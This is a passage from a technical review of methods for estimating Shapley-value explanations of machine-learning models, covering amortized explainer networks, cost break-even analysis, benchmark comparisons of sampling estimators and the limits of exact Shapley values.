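Training the explainer requires many queries, and averaging each one over background data would make it slow. By default, Jethani and colleagues first train a separate network to handle missing features. They replace the missing features of a training input with a mask value that never occurs in the data, and train the network to reproduce the original model's output on the complete input.

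Many complete inputs look the same once masked, so a masked-input network must give the same output for all of them. The output that minimises its loss is the average of the original model's outputs over those inputs, so an ideal network computes this conditional average in a single run. As described earlier, a feature can then receive credit in the Shapley values for being correlated with features the model uses.

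### How accurate and fast FastSHAP is

Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with sampling estimators on census, news and bankruptcy data, with 12, 60 and 96 features. Their reference values came from running KernelSHAP until it converged. To match FastSHAP's accuracy, the other estimators needed the following numbers of model evaluations per input:

| Estimator | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|
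| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with complementary pairs | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling with reversed orders | 200–500 |

The last row is the fairest measure of what the explainer saves. Newer estimators such as OddSHAP would probably need even fewer evaluations. On a fourth dataset, from a bank's marketing campaign, FastSHAP's advantage was similar whether f used the masked-input network, background averaging or a fixed baseline.

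The FastSHAP paper also tests the method on image classifiers, dividing each image into 196 patches. True Shapley values were out of reach, so the paper measures how the classifier's accuracy changes as the patches each method ranks highest are removed or added. Removing FastSHAP's top patches reduced accuracy faster than removing those of any other method, but KernelSHAP with the same masked-input network did better when patches were added to an empty image. Because FastSHAP did better in one test and KernelSHAP in the other, the results don't show which is closer to the true values.

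FastSHAP explained 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP with a fixed baseline took 1,090 minutes. FastSHAP also needed 146 minutes of training, so it was faster overall only beyond about 135 images. On CIFAR-10, where training took 694 minutes, this threshold was about 1,530 images.

### Learning from noisy estimates

In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed that training an explainer network doesn't require a special loss. They make a noisy estimate of each training input's Shapley values, which takes little compute, and train a network to predict these estimates by ordinary regression.

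To see why this can work, suppose that an estimator gives a random estimate φ̃ for an input, and that its average over many runs would be φ̄. For any prediction p:

average of ‖p − φ̃‖² = ‖p − φ̄‖² + N

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over the features, and N is the total variance of the estimates. N does not depend on p, so the best prediction is φ̄, which equals the true Shapley values φ if the estimator is unbiased. Otherwise the network still learns φ̄, and more training does not remove the squared error B = ‖φ̄ − φ‖².

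In the three-feature game, an estimate from a single random order of the features might be (2, 10, 0) or (12, 0, 0), and N is 48. The average over all orders is (6, 4, 2), so a network trained on many such estimates would converge to the right values. A biased estimator that always returned (5.5, 3.5, 1.5) would have a squared error of 0.75, far less than that of a typical single-order estimate, but a network trained on its output would learn the wrong values.

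Averaged over a dataset, the same argument limits the true loss L in terms of the loss L̃ on noisy estimates:

(√(L̃ − N) − √B)² ≤ L ≤ (√(L̃ − N) + √B)²

Noise in the estimates slows learning. For a linear model, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss that is inversely proportional to the number of training steps and grows linearly with the noise. Doubling the variance of the estimates therefore at most doubles the number of steps needed to guarantee a given excess loss.

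In practice, each training input has only one estimate, so the network can average out noise only across similar inputs. A network that memorised its training estimates would reproduce their errors. If an input's Shapley values differ sharply from those of similar inputs, the network's prediction may be less accurate than the training estimate for that input.

FastSHAP is closely related to this method. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* that, for a fixed set of coalitions, FastSHAP's loss equals a constant plus a weighted squared distance from the KernelSHAP estimate for those coalitions. Minimising the loss therefore amounts to regression on noisy KernelSHAP estimates. Consistent with this, Covert and colleagues found that the two methods had similar accuracy with the same amount of computation.

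### How much data and computation it takes

Covert and colleagues trained an explainer for a vision transformer on Imagenette, again with 196 patches. Even when the training estimates used only 512 KernelSHAP samples per image, the explainer was much more accurate than those estimates. It was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. Training on estimates from SGD-Shapley, which is known to be biased, produced a poor explainer, as the theory predicts.

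For a fair comparison, KernelSHAP was given 2,440 samples per image and the explainer's training estimates 2,257, to offset the compute used to train the explainer. The explainer had a lower error at every dataset size tested, from 250 to 10,000 images. Training an explainer can therefore be worthwhile even for only a few hundred images.

The explainer needed larger datasets for data valuation, where the players are training examples and f(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. On particle-physics and census data, it helped little with 250 examples but a lot with 10,000. On CIFAR-10, with only five samples per image, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the reference values, compared with 0.58 for the raw estimates. The squared error fell substantially with as few as 1,000 images, but the correlation improved only with about 5,000 or more.

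Covert and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the noise is too high, and that it is hard to predict how many samples a given accuracy requires.

### Weighted values and additive explainers

The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. *FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) trains explainers for weighted Shapley values, which use two parameters, α and β, to give small or large coalitions more weight. It keeps FastSHAP's loss but changes how often each coalition size appears in training.

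The regression only approximates the weighted values, and it requires the number of features to be much larger than the largest parameter, which can be 16. That is reasonable for an image of 1,024 pixels but doubtful for a table with 20 columns. Weighted values also don't satisfy completeness in general, so the two queries FastSHAP uses for its correction don't determine what the values should sum to.

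Panda and colleagues tested FW-Shapley in the same way as FastSHAP, by measuring how accurate a classifier became as they added the highest-ranked pixels. FW-Shapley scored 27% better than FastSHAP on average. They didn't compare its outputs with true weighted Shapley values, so the gain may come from the different weights and is little evidence that the estimates are accurate. For data valuation, FW-Shapley found mislabelled images about as well as KNN-Shapley, a fast specialised method, and was 14 times faster even with half an hour of training included.

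InstaSHAP, by Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, restricts what the explainer can learn. FastSHAP's output for one feature can depend on the whole input. InstaSHAP instead learns a function g_T for each small group T, which sees only the features in T. With f_x(∅) set to zero, it minimises the average of:

[ f_x(S) − Σ g_T(x_T) over the listed T contained in S ]²

Each g_T(x_T) serves as a Möbius coefficient, so dividing it equally among the features in T gives the Shapley values. Restricting g_T to the features in T is reasonable because the true Möbius coefficient of T also depends only on those features. The approximation error comes from leaving out larger groups.

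On synthetic data with ten features, InstaSHAP estimated Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP throughout training. Enouen and Liu built those data from functions of small groups of features, which favours their method. On bird photographs, a standard image network identified the species correctly 65.0% of the time, compared with 33.2% for an additive model that looked at one patch at a time and 46.8% for one that combined blocks of three by three patches. Models limited to small groups of patches evidently miss much of what the image network uses.

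Enouen and Liu suggest testing whether Shapley values suit a task by comparing the original model's accuracy with that of an additive model without interactions. If the additive model can match the original, Shapley values probably lose little information. A large gap suggests that they hide important interactions, although the additive model could also just need better training.

### Explaining physical fields on any grid

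Neural operators predict how a physical field, such as temperature or airflow, changes over time. The same model can accept a field measured at 128 points or at 1,024, but FastSHAP has a fixed set of outputs, so a different grid would require a new explainer.

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts a density over space, whose integral over any region is that region's Shapley value. As a grid becomes finer, each cell's Shapley value shrinks, but under suitable smoothness conditions its value per unit of area approaches a limit called the Aumann–Shapley value. OperatorSHAP learns this density by applying FastSHAP's loss to grids of several sizes.

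Stiller and colleagues tested it on twelve physics datasets. Their reference values came mainly from RegressionMSR, with 300,000 model runs per explained point. On a dataset of shallow-water flow, the median correlations with these values were:

| Grid points | OperatorSHAP | RegressionMSR | KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.949 | 0.970 | 0.729 |
| 256 | 0.964 | 0.850 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
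| 1,024 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.136 | 0.898 |

RegressionMSR and KernelSHAP were allowed 1,024 runs on the two smaller grids and 2,048 on the largest, which is only two per feature. Integrated Gradients, which follows the model's gradient from a baseline to the input, was about as accurate as OperatorSHAP on most datasets and needs no training. It fails when the output is a yes-or-no decision, because the gradient is then zero almost everywhere. OperatorSHAP still worked well there.

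Stiller and colleagues checked the explainer on the heat equation, whose Aumann–Shapley density has an exact formula, so the check didn't depend on another estimator. The explainer's output matched the formula.

OperatorSHAP must produce between 11,000 and 370,000 explanations to save as many model runs as its training used, depending on the dataset and the method it replaces. Stiller and colleagues expect few users outside industry to need that many before the model changes.

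### Explaining answers about images

Vision-language models sometimes guess the answer to a question about an image from the wording of the question alone. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measure this with Shapley values. The features are the tokens of the question and regions of the image. f(S) is how much closer the features in S bring the answer to the one the model would give without the image. They combine the Shapley values into a single score of how much the answer depends on the text.

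The explainer Seq2SHAP learns from KernelSHAP estimates based on 512 coalitions per example. Computing these estimates once avoids running the large model again in each of 250 passes through the training data. Each explanation then takes two runs of the model, one on the image and question and one on the text alone, plus one run of the explainer. The explainer reads the model's internal activations, so it doesn't work on a model behind a commercial interface.

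On Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, Seq2SHAP compared with KernelSHAP as follows:

| Method | Time per example | Correlation on POPE | Correlation on VLind-Bench-LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 1,500 coalitions | 23.37 s | reference | reference |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 3.30 s | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Seq2SHAP | 0.13 s | 0.989 | 0.991 |

POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, which the explainer never saw in training. VLind-Bench-LP pairs unrealistic images with statements that sound true or false from common sense alone.

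The correlations are for the overall score, which Seq2SHAP is explicitly trained to match. The table doesn't show how accurate the individual token values are, because averaging over tokens can hide errors in them. In a rough check on 32 examples, Seq2SHAP and KernelSHAP gave similarly small values to tokens with almost no effect.

KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions is the fairer comparison, since it was slightly more accurate than Seq2SHAP. Seq2SHAP is about 25 times faster than this version, not 180. The training estimates required about five million model runs, so Seq2SHAP reduces total computation only after roughly 25,000 explanations.

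### Errors that a user cannot see

A sampling estimator can report a standard error for each input, and more queries will reduce it. An explainer network outputs only its estimates of the Shapley values, without a measure of their error. Completeness is not evidence of accuracy either, because FastSHAP's correction makes any output complete.

The training loss is also hard to interpret. Interactions between features keep it above zero even when the predicted Shapley values are exact, so a high loss can mean a poor explainer or a model with strong interactions.

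Panda and colleagues prove that an explainer's average error is at most √(σ(L − L*)), where L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and σ is a constant. L* is unknown in practice. The bound applies only to the average over inputs, so the error on a single input can exceed it.

A user can estimate an explainer's average error by running a sampling estimator for a long time on a few hundred inputs and comparing its results with the explainer's. That estimate only applies to similar inputs. Covert and colleagues found that their data-valuation network was almost as accurate on new CIFAR-10 images as on its training images, but both sets came from the same collection. People often want explanations for unusual inputs, such as a rare disease or a surprising error. These are the inputs for which the explainer had the fewest similar training examples.

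An explainer also describes only one version of a model. After the model is updated, the explainer's outputs may be out of date, and the user can't tell this from the outputs alone. The user has to retrain the explainer, along with the masked-input network if there is one.

### When the masked-input network fails

An explainer trained on the outputs of a masked-input network explains that network, which may handle missing features badly. *SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the SHAP zero paper, compared FastSHAP with KernelSHAP on two of its biological models. FastSHAP's correlation with KernelSHAP was −0.39 for the guide-RNA model TIGER and 0.08 for the DNA-repair model inDelphi, whereas SHAP zero's correlations were above 0.8.

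Tsui and colleagues blame the masked-input network. Both models are very sensitive to a few positions, and when those are masked, the network has to predict an average over very different outputs. They argue that it could learn to do this only by training on almost every possible sequence. Images are easier because a few missing pixels rarely change the output much.

The explanation is plausible, but "almost every possible sequence" seems too strong. SHAP zero estimates similar averages for TIGER from four million sequences, a tiny fraction of the 4^26 possible. A masked-input network might do better if it were trained on millions of the model's predictions on random sequences. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the explainer was poorly trained.

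Jethani and colleagues showed on the marketing data that FastSHAP can work without a masked-input network. Training an explainer directly on background averages of TIGER and inDelphi would show which network caused the problem, but would take many more model runs.

### Correcting a network's guess with more queries

If an explainer's output is roughly right, a few queries of the original model might be enough to correct it. RegressionMSR corrects other surrogates by estimating the Shapley values of the residual and adding them to the surrogate's. An explainer could be corrected the same way, by subtracting from f an additive function with the explainer's values and estimating the Shapley values of the remainder.

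Subtracting the explainer's prediction φ̂_i from every credit of feature i and adding it back at the end doesn't change the permutation sampling estimate. KernelSHAP's estimates don't change either, because its regression already fits the best additive function. Only interactions between features cause noise in these estimators, and an explainer that outputs one number per feature doesn't predict those interactions.

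With MSR, the subtraction can even increase the variance. In the three-feature game, subtracting an additive function with the exact Shapley values raises the variance of a single query's estimate of φ_1 from 5.33 to 46.7. The exact values predict the outputs for small coalitions badly, so the residuals are larger than the original outputs. An explainer that also predicts interactions, as InstaSHAP does, would be a more promising starting point.

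Another option is to take a weighted average of the explainer's guess and a sampled estimate. If their errors are independent, average to zero and are equally large, equal weights halve the mean squared error. The sampled estimate should get more weight as the number of queries grows, so that the result still converges to the true Shapley values. The right weights depend on the size of the explainer's error, which a user can measure only on average. For an unusual input, the guess may deserve much less weight than that average suggests.

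## How accuracy and cost compare across methods

Explaining N inputs one at a time costs pN, where p is the cost of one explanation. With a sketch or an explainer network, the total is C + qN, where C is the one-time cost and q is the cost of each explanation afterwards. The totals are equal when pN = C + qN, so the one-time cost pays off after

N = C/(p − q)

inputs. The costs can be in seconds, model runs or money.

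### When a one-time cost pays off

Tsui and colleagues report SHAP zero's time per sequence with the sketch already spread over all the sequences they explained. For the guide-RNA model TIGER, 6.5 seconds for each of 1,038 sequences makes about 6,750 seconds in total. If the sketch took all of that time, so that q is zero, dividing by KernelSHAP's 109 seconds per sequence gives a break-even point of about 62 sequences. The same calculation works for their other two models, and for SHAP-IQ, which estimates interactions:

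| Model | SHAP zero, total time | Break-even against KernelSHAP | Break-even against SHAP-IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 1.9 hours | 62 sequences | 1 sequence |
| inDelphi | 89 hours | 97 sequences | 2 sequences |
| Tranception | 17 hours | 59 sequences | 27 sequences |

Setting q to zero makes these estimates slightly pessimistic. If some of the total time was spent on individual explanations, the sketch took less time and starts saving time sooner.

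Users with access to a network's internals can use DeepSHAP, a much faster method that estimates Shapley values from the network's activations. Tsui and colleagues extrapolate that SHAP zero takes less total time than DeepSHAP on TIGER only beyond 25,000 sequences, which implies that DeepSHAP takes about 0.27 seconds per sequence. However, DeepSHAP cannot estimate higher-order interactions.

The break-even point depends more on the number of model runs than on the model's speed, which mostly cancels out of the formula because it affects both C and p. TIGER's sketch took 4.0 million runs, so a break-even point of 62 implies about 64,000 runs per KernelSHAP explanation, if the runs took up nearly all the time. An estimator with a fixed baseline and 100 queries per position would need 2,600 runs per sequence, and the sketch would then break even after about 1,500 sequences, more than Tsui and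 colleagues explained. If each query used 50 background rows instead, the sketch would break even after about 31 sequences.

A fair comparison therefore sets p to the fewest model runs needed for an explanation as accurate as the sketch's. TIGER's sketch has an R² of only 0.55, so matching its accuracy might take far fewer than 64,000 runs.

The formula also holds only if the sketch is accurate enough. Suppose this happens with probability r, and that otherwise the user has to explain every input separately. The expected saving is then r(p − q)N − C, and the break-even point rises to C/[r(p − q)]. If r = 0.5, TIGER's break-even point is 124 sequences. The count of explained inputs also restarts whenever the model changes.

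Explainer networks often need more inputs than this, up to roughly 25,000 for Seq2SHAP. A training procedure can use that many explanations, though few people would read them. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B with an objective that uses Shapley values to measure and penalise reliance on a question's text instead of the image. The model's accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP rose to 68.1%, compared with 60.9% after the same fine-tuning without the penalty.

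### Accuracy for the same number of queries

Below the break-even point, the choice is among methods that explain one input at a time. Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven of them on two deep networks (DistilBERT and a vision transformer) and six tree ensembles, with 14 to 101 features per model. They explained 30 predictions of each model, using about 100 queries per feature, or 1,440 to 11,126 queries per prediction.

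This table gives the average rank of seven methods over the models, and their mean squared errors, in millionths, on one tree ensemble and one deep network:

| Method | Average rank | Error on breast-cancer trees, 30 features | Error on DistilBERT, 14 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 4.2 | 46 |
| RegressionMSR | 2.62 | 300 | 31 |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.25 | 32 | 77 |
| Trees without correction | 5.00 | 420 | 360 |
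| Permutation sampling | 5.62 | 110 | 620 |
| FFD-RD (a fixed design) | 5.75 | 0.64 | 1,600 |
| FourierSHAP | 9.12 | 77,000 | 19,000 |

FFD-RD's rank covers only the four models with at most 30 features.

OddSHAP came first on all four models with 60 or more features and second on the other four. RegressionMSR had the lowest error on both deep networks, slightly below OddSHAP's. On DistilBERT, the square root of the error was about 0.006 per token for RegressionMSR, 0.007 for OddSHAP and 0.025 for permutation sampling.

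The order below first place is less certain. On the crime-prediction model, RegressionMSR had a lower mean error than Leverage SHAP but a higher median error, so a few difficult predictions determined which ranked higher. On breast-cancer data, RegressionMSR's error was about nine times Leverage SHAP's in this comparison, but about a third of Leverage SHAP's in an earlier benchmark by Witter and colleagues. They explained a random forest instead of boosted trees, used 40 queries per feature instead of 100, and filled in absent features from a single baseline. Any of these differences could matter, so one dataset is a poor basis for choosing between the two methods.

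Nearly all the benchmarks come from researchers testing their own methods. Teal Witter is an author of the papers on Leverage SHAP, RegressionMSR, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG. This shared authorship makes careless implementations of the competing methods less likely, but an independent comparison would still be useful.

The ranking also depends on the number of queries. With fewer than 10 queries per feature, OddSHAP relies on its trees alone and was about as accurate as RegressionMSR or Leverage SHAP. According to Witter and colleagues, ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP up to about five queries per feature, after which KernelSHAP is more accurate.

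ShapleyOG is newer than this benchmark and chooses its coalitions adaptively. In tests by Rundel and colleagues, its average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5 at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP. They divided each squared error by the sum of the squared true Shapley values, which makes errors comparable between models with different output scales.

RegressionMSR has a larger advantage for rules other than the Shapley value, such as the Banzhaf value and weighted Shapley values. Across twelve sets of weights, including the ordinary Shapley weights, Witter and colleagues found that its average error with a tree-based surrogate was 390 times lower than that of the best earlier estimator. With a linear surrogate, the error was still about 70 times lower, so most of the gain doesn't depend on using trees to explain the random forests in this test.

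### Why FourierSHAP ranks last here

FourierSHAP had a higher error than plain MSR on all eight models, even though MSR only takes weighted averages of the outputs. For this comparison, Fumagalli and colleagues rebuilt the Fourier approximation for every prediction, using only that prediction's queries, whereas Gorji and colleagues intended it to be built once and used for many inputs.

A budget of 100 queries per feature is probably too small for FourierSHAP. The search that Gorji and colleagues use needs on the order of n × s model runs to find s coefficients, so this budget can recover at most on the order of 100 coefficients. For comparison, TIGER's sketch took about 153,000 runs per position. FourierSHAP also does not correct for the coefficients it misses, so they add directly to the error of the Shapley values. OddSHAP uses the same Fourier basis but refits its terms so that such errors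 shrink with more queries, which suggests that the basis itself is not the cause.

In the benchmark, explaining 30 predictions of the breast-cancer model took about 68,000 queries. Each query ran the model on 50 background rows, for a total of 3.4 million runs, nearly as many as TIGER's sketch took. A single sketch of the whole model could have used all of these runs. Nobody has tested how accurate such a sketch would be, and the model's numerical features would first have to be divided into ranges. FourierSHAP's rank of 9.12 is therefore a good reason not to rebuild the sketch for each input, but little evidence about a sketch that serves thousands of inputs.

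### A fixed design that assumes away high-order interactions

FFD-RD comes from an older field, the statistical design of experiments. An experiment with n factors, each either on or off, has 2^n possible settings, just as an input with n features has 2^n coalitions. A fractional factorial design is a fixed selection of these settings. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that this saves runs but makes some higher-order interactions impossible to estimate. Experimenters traditionally use scientific knowledge to decide which interactions they can ignore, but that knowledge is usually missing for a black-box model.

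The three-feature game shows what happens when an ignored interaction isn't zero. Suppose we query only the coalitions {1}, {2}, {3} and {1,2,3}, whose outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 12. To estimate F({1}), we multiply each output by the parity function of {1} and average:

(−2 + 0 + 0 − 12)/4 = −3.5

The true coefficient is −2.75. In these four coalitions, the parity function of {2,3} is always the negative of the parity function of {1}, so the queries cannot distinguish the two. The estimate is therefore F({1}) − F({2,3}) = −2.75 − 0.75 = −3.5. Statisticians call this aliasing. If F({2,3}) were zero, the estimate would be exact.

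Larger designs push the aliasing to higher orders. FFD-RD, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, treats every interaction of order 5 or higher as zero. Interactions among an even number of features don't affect Shapley values, so only single-feature effects and three-way interactions remain. A feature's Shapley value depends on the three-way interactions only through the sum of those that contain it, so the method doesn't have to estimate each one separately. For n features, a number of queries that grows with n² can therefore be enough, even though the number of three-way interactions grows with n³.

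The assumption works well for tree ensembles. Fumagalli and colleagues report that, with the same number of queries, FFD-RD was more accurate than OddSHAP on four of the six tree models and about equally accurate on the other two. The result is less clear for one of the four, the real-estate model, because OddSHAP had the lower mean error at 100 queries per feature.

The assumption fails on the deep networks, where high-order interactions do matter. FFD-RD's error was about 41 times OddSHAP's on the vision transformer, close to the 35-fold gap on DistilBERT mentioned earlier. These models' outputs contain no random noise, so FFD-RD's estimates should have been nearly exact if the models had no interactions of order 5 or higher.

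A method can leave out high-order interactions and still be fairly accurate, however. The version of PolySHAP in the benchmark has no terms above order 3, yet its error was 20 times lower than FFD-RD's on DistilBERT and 14 times lower on the vision transformer. In PolySHAP's regression, the missing interactions act as noise that shrinks with more queries, while a fixed design adds them to the estimates of lower-order effects. PolySHAP's three-way terms didn't help on these two networks, where Leverage SHAP, which has no interaction terms, was slightly more accurate.

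Zhou and colleagues also proposed using extra samples to reduce the bias. In the benchmark, this correction helped only on the vision transformer, where the error fell to about an eighth of its uncorrected level but was still five times OddSHAP's.

### Few queries per input, many inputs

Studies of language models often use far fewer queries than these benchmarks. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affect the answers of five language models to 285 questions. It used 200 coalitions per question, which took 57,000 calls to each model. A budget of 100 queries per feature would have required 2.85 million calls to each model.

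Using few queries on each of many inputs can make sense when estimating an average effect. Two queries per feature would explain any single question poorly, but the study was designed to find which adjectives matter in general. If the sampling errors for different questions are independent and average to zero, averaging over 285 questions reduces the error by a factor of about 17. The ten strongest adjectives were statistically significant in all five models, while estimates for the middle of the ranking remained noisy.

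Two follow-up experiments used five features at a time and brought the total to about 1.4 million calls. They sampled 100 coalitions per question and condition, but five features form only 32 coalitions. Querying each coalition once would have given exact Shapley values with about a third of the calls. The extra calls are useful only if a model's output varies between identical prompts.

### Where exact values are missing

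Researchers can compute exact Shapley values for models with more than about 30 features only when the model has a convenient structure, such as a tree ensemble. The benchmarks with the most features therefore mostly test models with only low-order interactions, whose Shapley values are easier to approximate.

The text benchmarks for OddSHAP and ShapleyOG use at most 14 tokens. The experiments with SPEX and ProxySPEX use inputs of hundreds of words, but they measure R² on random masks rather than the error of the Shapley values. Because a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other, these results don't show whether ProxySPEX or OddSHAP gives more accurate Shapley values for a long prompt.

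Researchers could close part of this gap with no more model calls than they already make. The 1.4 million calls in *Investigating Linguistic Steering* would be enough to evaluate every coalition of features for 21 prompts with 16 features each. The features could be sentences or paragraphs, so the prompts wouldn't have to be short.

When there are too many features to compute exact Shapley values, an unbiased estimate can replace them, as it does in training explainer networks. The average squared difference between the estimate being tested and an independent one from permutation sampling equals the tested estimate's squared error plus the sampling variance N. N can be estimated from how much each feature's credit varies between permutations, and subtracting it leaves the squared error. For example, if the average squared difference is 0.05 and N is 0.03, the squared error is about 0.02.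 The result is noisy when N is much larger than the error, so this method works best as an average over many inputs. It requires no assumption about how features interact in the model and works for prompts of any length.

### Choosing a method

If the model is a tree ensemble and its structure is available, TreeSHAP gives exact values and there is no need to estimate them. For a black box, the evidence supports these choices:

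| Inputs to explain | Features | Cost per query | Interactions needed? | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Up to about 16 | Low | Either | Query every coalition | Exact, with at most 65,536 queries |
| Few | 17 to about 100 | Below 0.1 s | No | OddSHAP, with at least 10 queries per feature | Average rank of 1.50 in the tests of Fumagalli and colleagues |
| Few | Up to about 100 | 0.1 s or more, one query at a time | No | ShapleyOG | Lower error than OddSHAP for the same total time in the tests of Rundel and colleagues |
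| Few | Up to about 100 | High, under 10 queries per feature, run in parallel | No | Leverage SHAP with complementary pairs | OddSHAP showed no clear advantage at these budgets |
| Few | Up to about 60, with only low-order interactions | Any | No | FFD-RD | Ahead on four tree models, but 35 to 41 times OddSHAP's error on deep networks |
| Few | Hundreds of words | Any | Yes | ProxySPEX | High R² with about a tenth of SPEX's queries; Shapley error unmeasured |
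| Hundreds, for an average effect | About 100 | High | No | KernelSHAP with few queries per input | Two queries per feature identified the strongest adjectives |
| More than about 100 | 10 to 40 positions with few possible letters | Any | Yes | SHAP zero | Break-even after 59 to 97 sequences, but the sketch's R² ranged from 0.55 to 0.97 |
| Thousands | Binary | Any | No | FourierSHAP, built once | 10 to 10,000 times faster than KernelSHAP once the sketch exists |
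| Thousands or more, similar to the training data | Images or text with images | Any | No | Explainer network | Break-even after 135 to 1,530 images for FastSHAP and about 25,000 explanations for Seq2SHAP |

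## What an exact Shapley value still leaves out

More queries reduce the error in estimated Shapley values, but even exact values can mislead. They summarize the model's outputs on 2^n coalitions in n numbers, which loses information that more queries cannot restore. They also depend only on masked versions of one input to one model, so they may not apply to nearby inputs or retrained models.

### Different models with the same Shapley values

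The three-feature game has Shapley values of 6, 4 and 2. So does an additive model that uses these numbers as weights:

| Features kept | Output of the game | Output of the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 12 |

The additive model and the game agree only when all the features are kept or none are. Deleting feature 3 from the full input lowers the additive model's output by 2 and the game's by 6, and nobody could tell from the Shapley values alone which drop to expect. With 20 features and a fixed f(∅), a model has 1,048,575 other outputs, and its Shapley values put only 20 constraints on them.

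As calculated earlier, the additive Shapley surrogate has an R² of only 0.03 for the game, while the best additive fit reaches 0.70. Most of that gap comes from the constant, not the weights. The Shapley surrogate must output 0 when no features are kept, which makes its average prediction 6, whereas the game's average is 2.75. Lowering every prediction by 3.25 while keeping the same weights raises R² to 0.69.

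Changing the constant doesn't always help this much. Suppose a model outputs 1 when all ten of its features are kept and 0 otherwise. Each Shapley value is 0.1, so the surrogate predicts about 0.5 for a typical random mask, although the true output is almost always 0. Its R² is about −280, or about −25 with the best constant. High-order interactions like this one may be one cause of the negative R² values for SHAP that Butler and colleagues cite.

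A defender of Shapley values can reply that they were meant to divide credit, not to predict masked outputs. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) derives them as the only allocation that is complete, symmetric and strongly monotonic. Strong monotonicity means that if a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, it receives at least as much credit in the first game. None of these conditions requires the values of the features in S to add up to f(S).

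An exact Shapley value doesn't measure the effect of removing a feature. A word with a Shapley value of 0.3 has been credited with 0.3 of the output, but deleting the word wouldn't necessarily lower the output by 0.3. One query with the word masked would measure that change exactly.

### One explanation for every masked input

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove that the problem isn't specific to Shapley values. They consider explanations that are functions themselves, such as additive surrogates, and want them to have three properties:

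- Interpretability: the explanation belongs to a chosen set of simple functions.
- Consistency: the explanation is the same function for every masked version of the input. (This has nothing to do with consistent estimators.)
- Efficiency: the explanation of each masked version matches the model's output there.

By the Impossible Trinity theorem, no method can give explanations that are simple, consistent and correct at every mask for every model. Consider a model f that is outside the set of simple functions. A consistent method explains f with one function g for all masks. If g matched f at every mask, g would be f, which isn't simple. So g is either not simple or wrong at some mask.

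Shapley values are not guaranteed to be consistent when features are deleted. In the game, the explanation of the full input is (6, 4, 2). If we delete feature 3 and explain the remaining input, features 1 and 2 receive 4 and 2. Each explanation adds up to the right output, 12 or 6, but we can't infer the second from the first. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a medical AI system recommends four units of insulin and credits three test results with 1, 1 and 2 units. A doctor would expect the system to recommend two units without the third result, but it might recommend three.

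The theorem is close to restating that a complicated function isn't simple. A second, more informative theorem applies when a user divides the masks into regions and gives each region its own simple explanation. The total error of these explanations plus their total distance from their average is at least the error of the best single explanation. For additive explanations of the game, the best single explanation has a root-mean-square error of 2.18, so a user can get below that error only by accepting explanations that disagree with each other.

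### Being right about a chosen set of interactions

Since a single simple explanation can't be right everywhere, Zhang and colleagues propose a weaker goal, which they call truthfulness. The user picks a set of groups, such as all groups of up to three features. An explanation is truthful if its Fourier coefficients for those groups equal the model's, even if it leaves out the other groups.

If the set contains only the empty group and the single features, the truthful explanation of the game is the best additive fit, with weights 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5. The Shapley surrogate isn't truthful in this sense, though each of its three feature coefficients is off by only 0.25.

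To estimate the chosen coefficients, Zhang and colleagues use Harmonica, an algorithm from earlier work on tuning machine-learning systems. It has three steps:

1. Query f on random masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2.
2. Fit the parity functions of the chosen groups to the outputs by regression, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients.
3. Return the fitted function as the explanation.

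The number of queries the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of chosen groups, but with the square of the sum of the absolute coefficients. The guarantee also requires the groups outside the chosen set to have little total weight.

Zhang and colleagues tested Harmonica on film reviews, masking sentences, and on ImageNet photographs divided into 16 regions. This table gives the sum of squared errors in the coefficients of all groups of up to three features:

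| Method | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica, order 3 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Harmonica, order 2 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 15.5 | 0.43 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 7.0 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 1.39 | 2.02 |

The paper's conclusion that Harmonica outperforms all the other methods holds for the third-order version, but on ImageNet both second-order Shapley indices did better than second-order Harmonica. The measure also favours Harmonica, which is designed to estimate exactly these coefficients.

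The paper's abstract reports errors up to 31.8 times lower than those of other methods. This figure compares Integrated Gradients, not SHAP, with Harmonica-anchor, a variant that chooses several masks as anchors and fits a separate explanation to the masks nearest each one. The variant used nine anchors, so it gave up some consistency to reduce the error. The comparison covered only the 17 masks that remove at most one of the 16 regions. It is therefore weak evidence about how much a user gains by replacing Shapley values with one Harmonica explanation.

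### Small changes to a feature

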